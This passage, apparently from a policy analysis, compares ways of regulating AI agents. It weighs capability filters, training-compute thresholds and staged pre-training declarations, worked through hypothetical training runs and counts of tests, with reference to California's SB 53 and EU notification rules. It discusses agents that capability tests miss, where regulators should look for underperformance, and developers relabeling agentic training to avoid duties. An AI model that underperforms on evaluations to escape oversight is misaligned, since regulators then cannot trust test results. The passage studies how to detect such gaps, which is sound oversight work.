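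A broader filter misses fewer agents. If it missed only 5% of agentic runs but let through 40% of the others, the final rule would miss 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24% of agents and raise false alarms for 4% of other runs. Developers would have to conduct 455 tests. Training compute can act as the filter instead, as Heim and Koessler propose, but a filter at 10^25 FLOP would exclude both Run A and Run B before testing, however capable the resulting agents were.

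In the staged design, the authority learns of 70 agents before training, and heavier duties then apply to 56 of them based on test results. This design finds fewer agents than the "either" design but needs less than a fifth of the tests. Developers have to disclose their plans early and amend the declaration when those plans change. The regulator has to protect this information, keep 160 files open until the results arrive, and pay for some tests of its own.

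The regulator can use those files to decide where to look for underperformance. Of the 160 declared runs, 95 would get low scores, and 14 of those 95 (about 15%) would be agents that the test had missed, compared with 30 of the 840 undeclared runs (less than 4%). An authority that could run only a few tests should therefore start with models whose developers said they were training an agent and then reported a poor result, but under the filter design it would never see those 95 files.

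The comparison can also expose relabeling. If a company releases a strong agent but has declared no agentic training, the authority has good reason to ask for its training records. The law could also require a late declaration from any developer that learns its undeclared model has reached the threshold. This would bring in up to 24 more agents, but only if their developers tested them, and it would give some developers a reason to avoid testing.

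By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether to update SB 53's definitions. Under the statute, it must consider whether developers can know before training that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability-based trigger alone makes it hard for developers to know in advance whether they are covered. A declaration of purpose makes this easier, but outsiders would find it hard to verify, at least until they can test the finished model.

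Under a staged duty based on purpose, the companies behind Runs A and B would both file before training, whatever they called their methods. If the capability threshold were an eight-hour horizon and the law used the top of the interval, both would then take on the heavier duties. Run C's developer would file nothing about agents, though it would still have to notify the European Commission because of the model's size.

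That developer would have to file a new declaration before later training the model on long tasks. Current law requires less notice of such a change. The developer would not have to notify the Commission again. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but large developers define what counts as substantial in their own safety frameworks.
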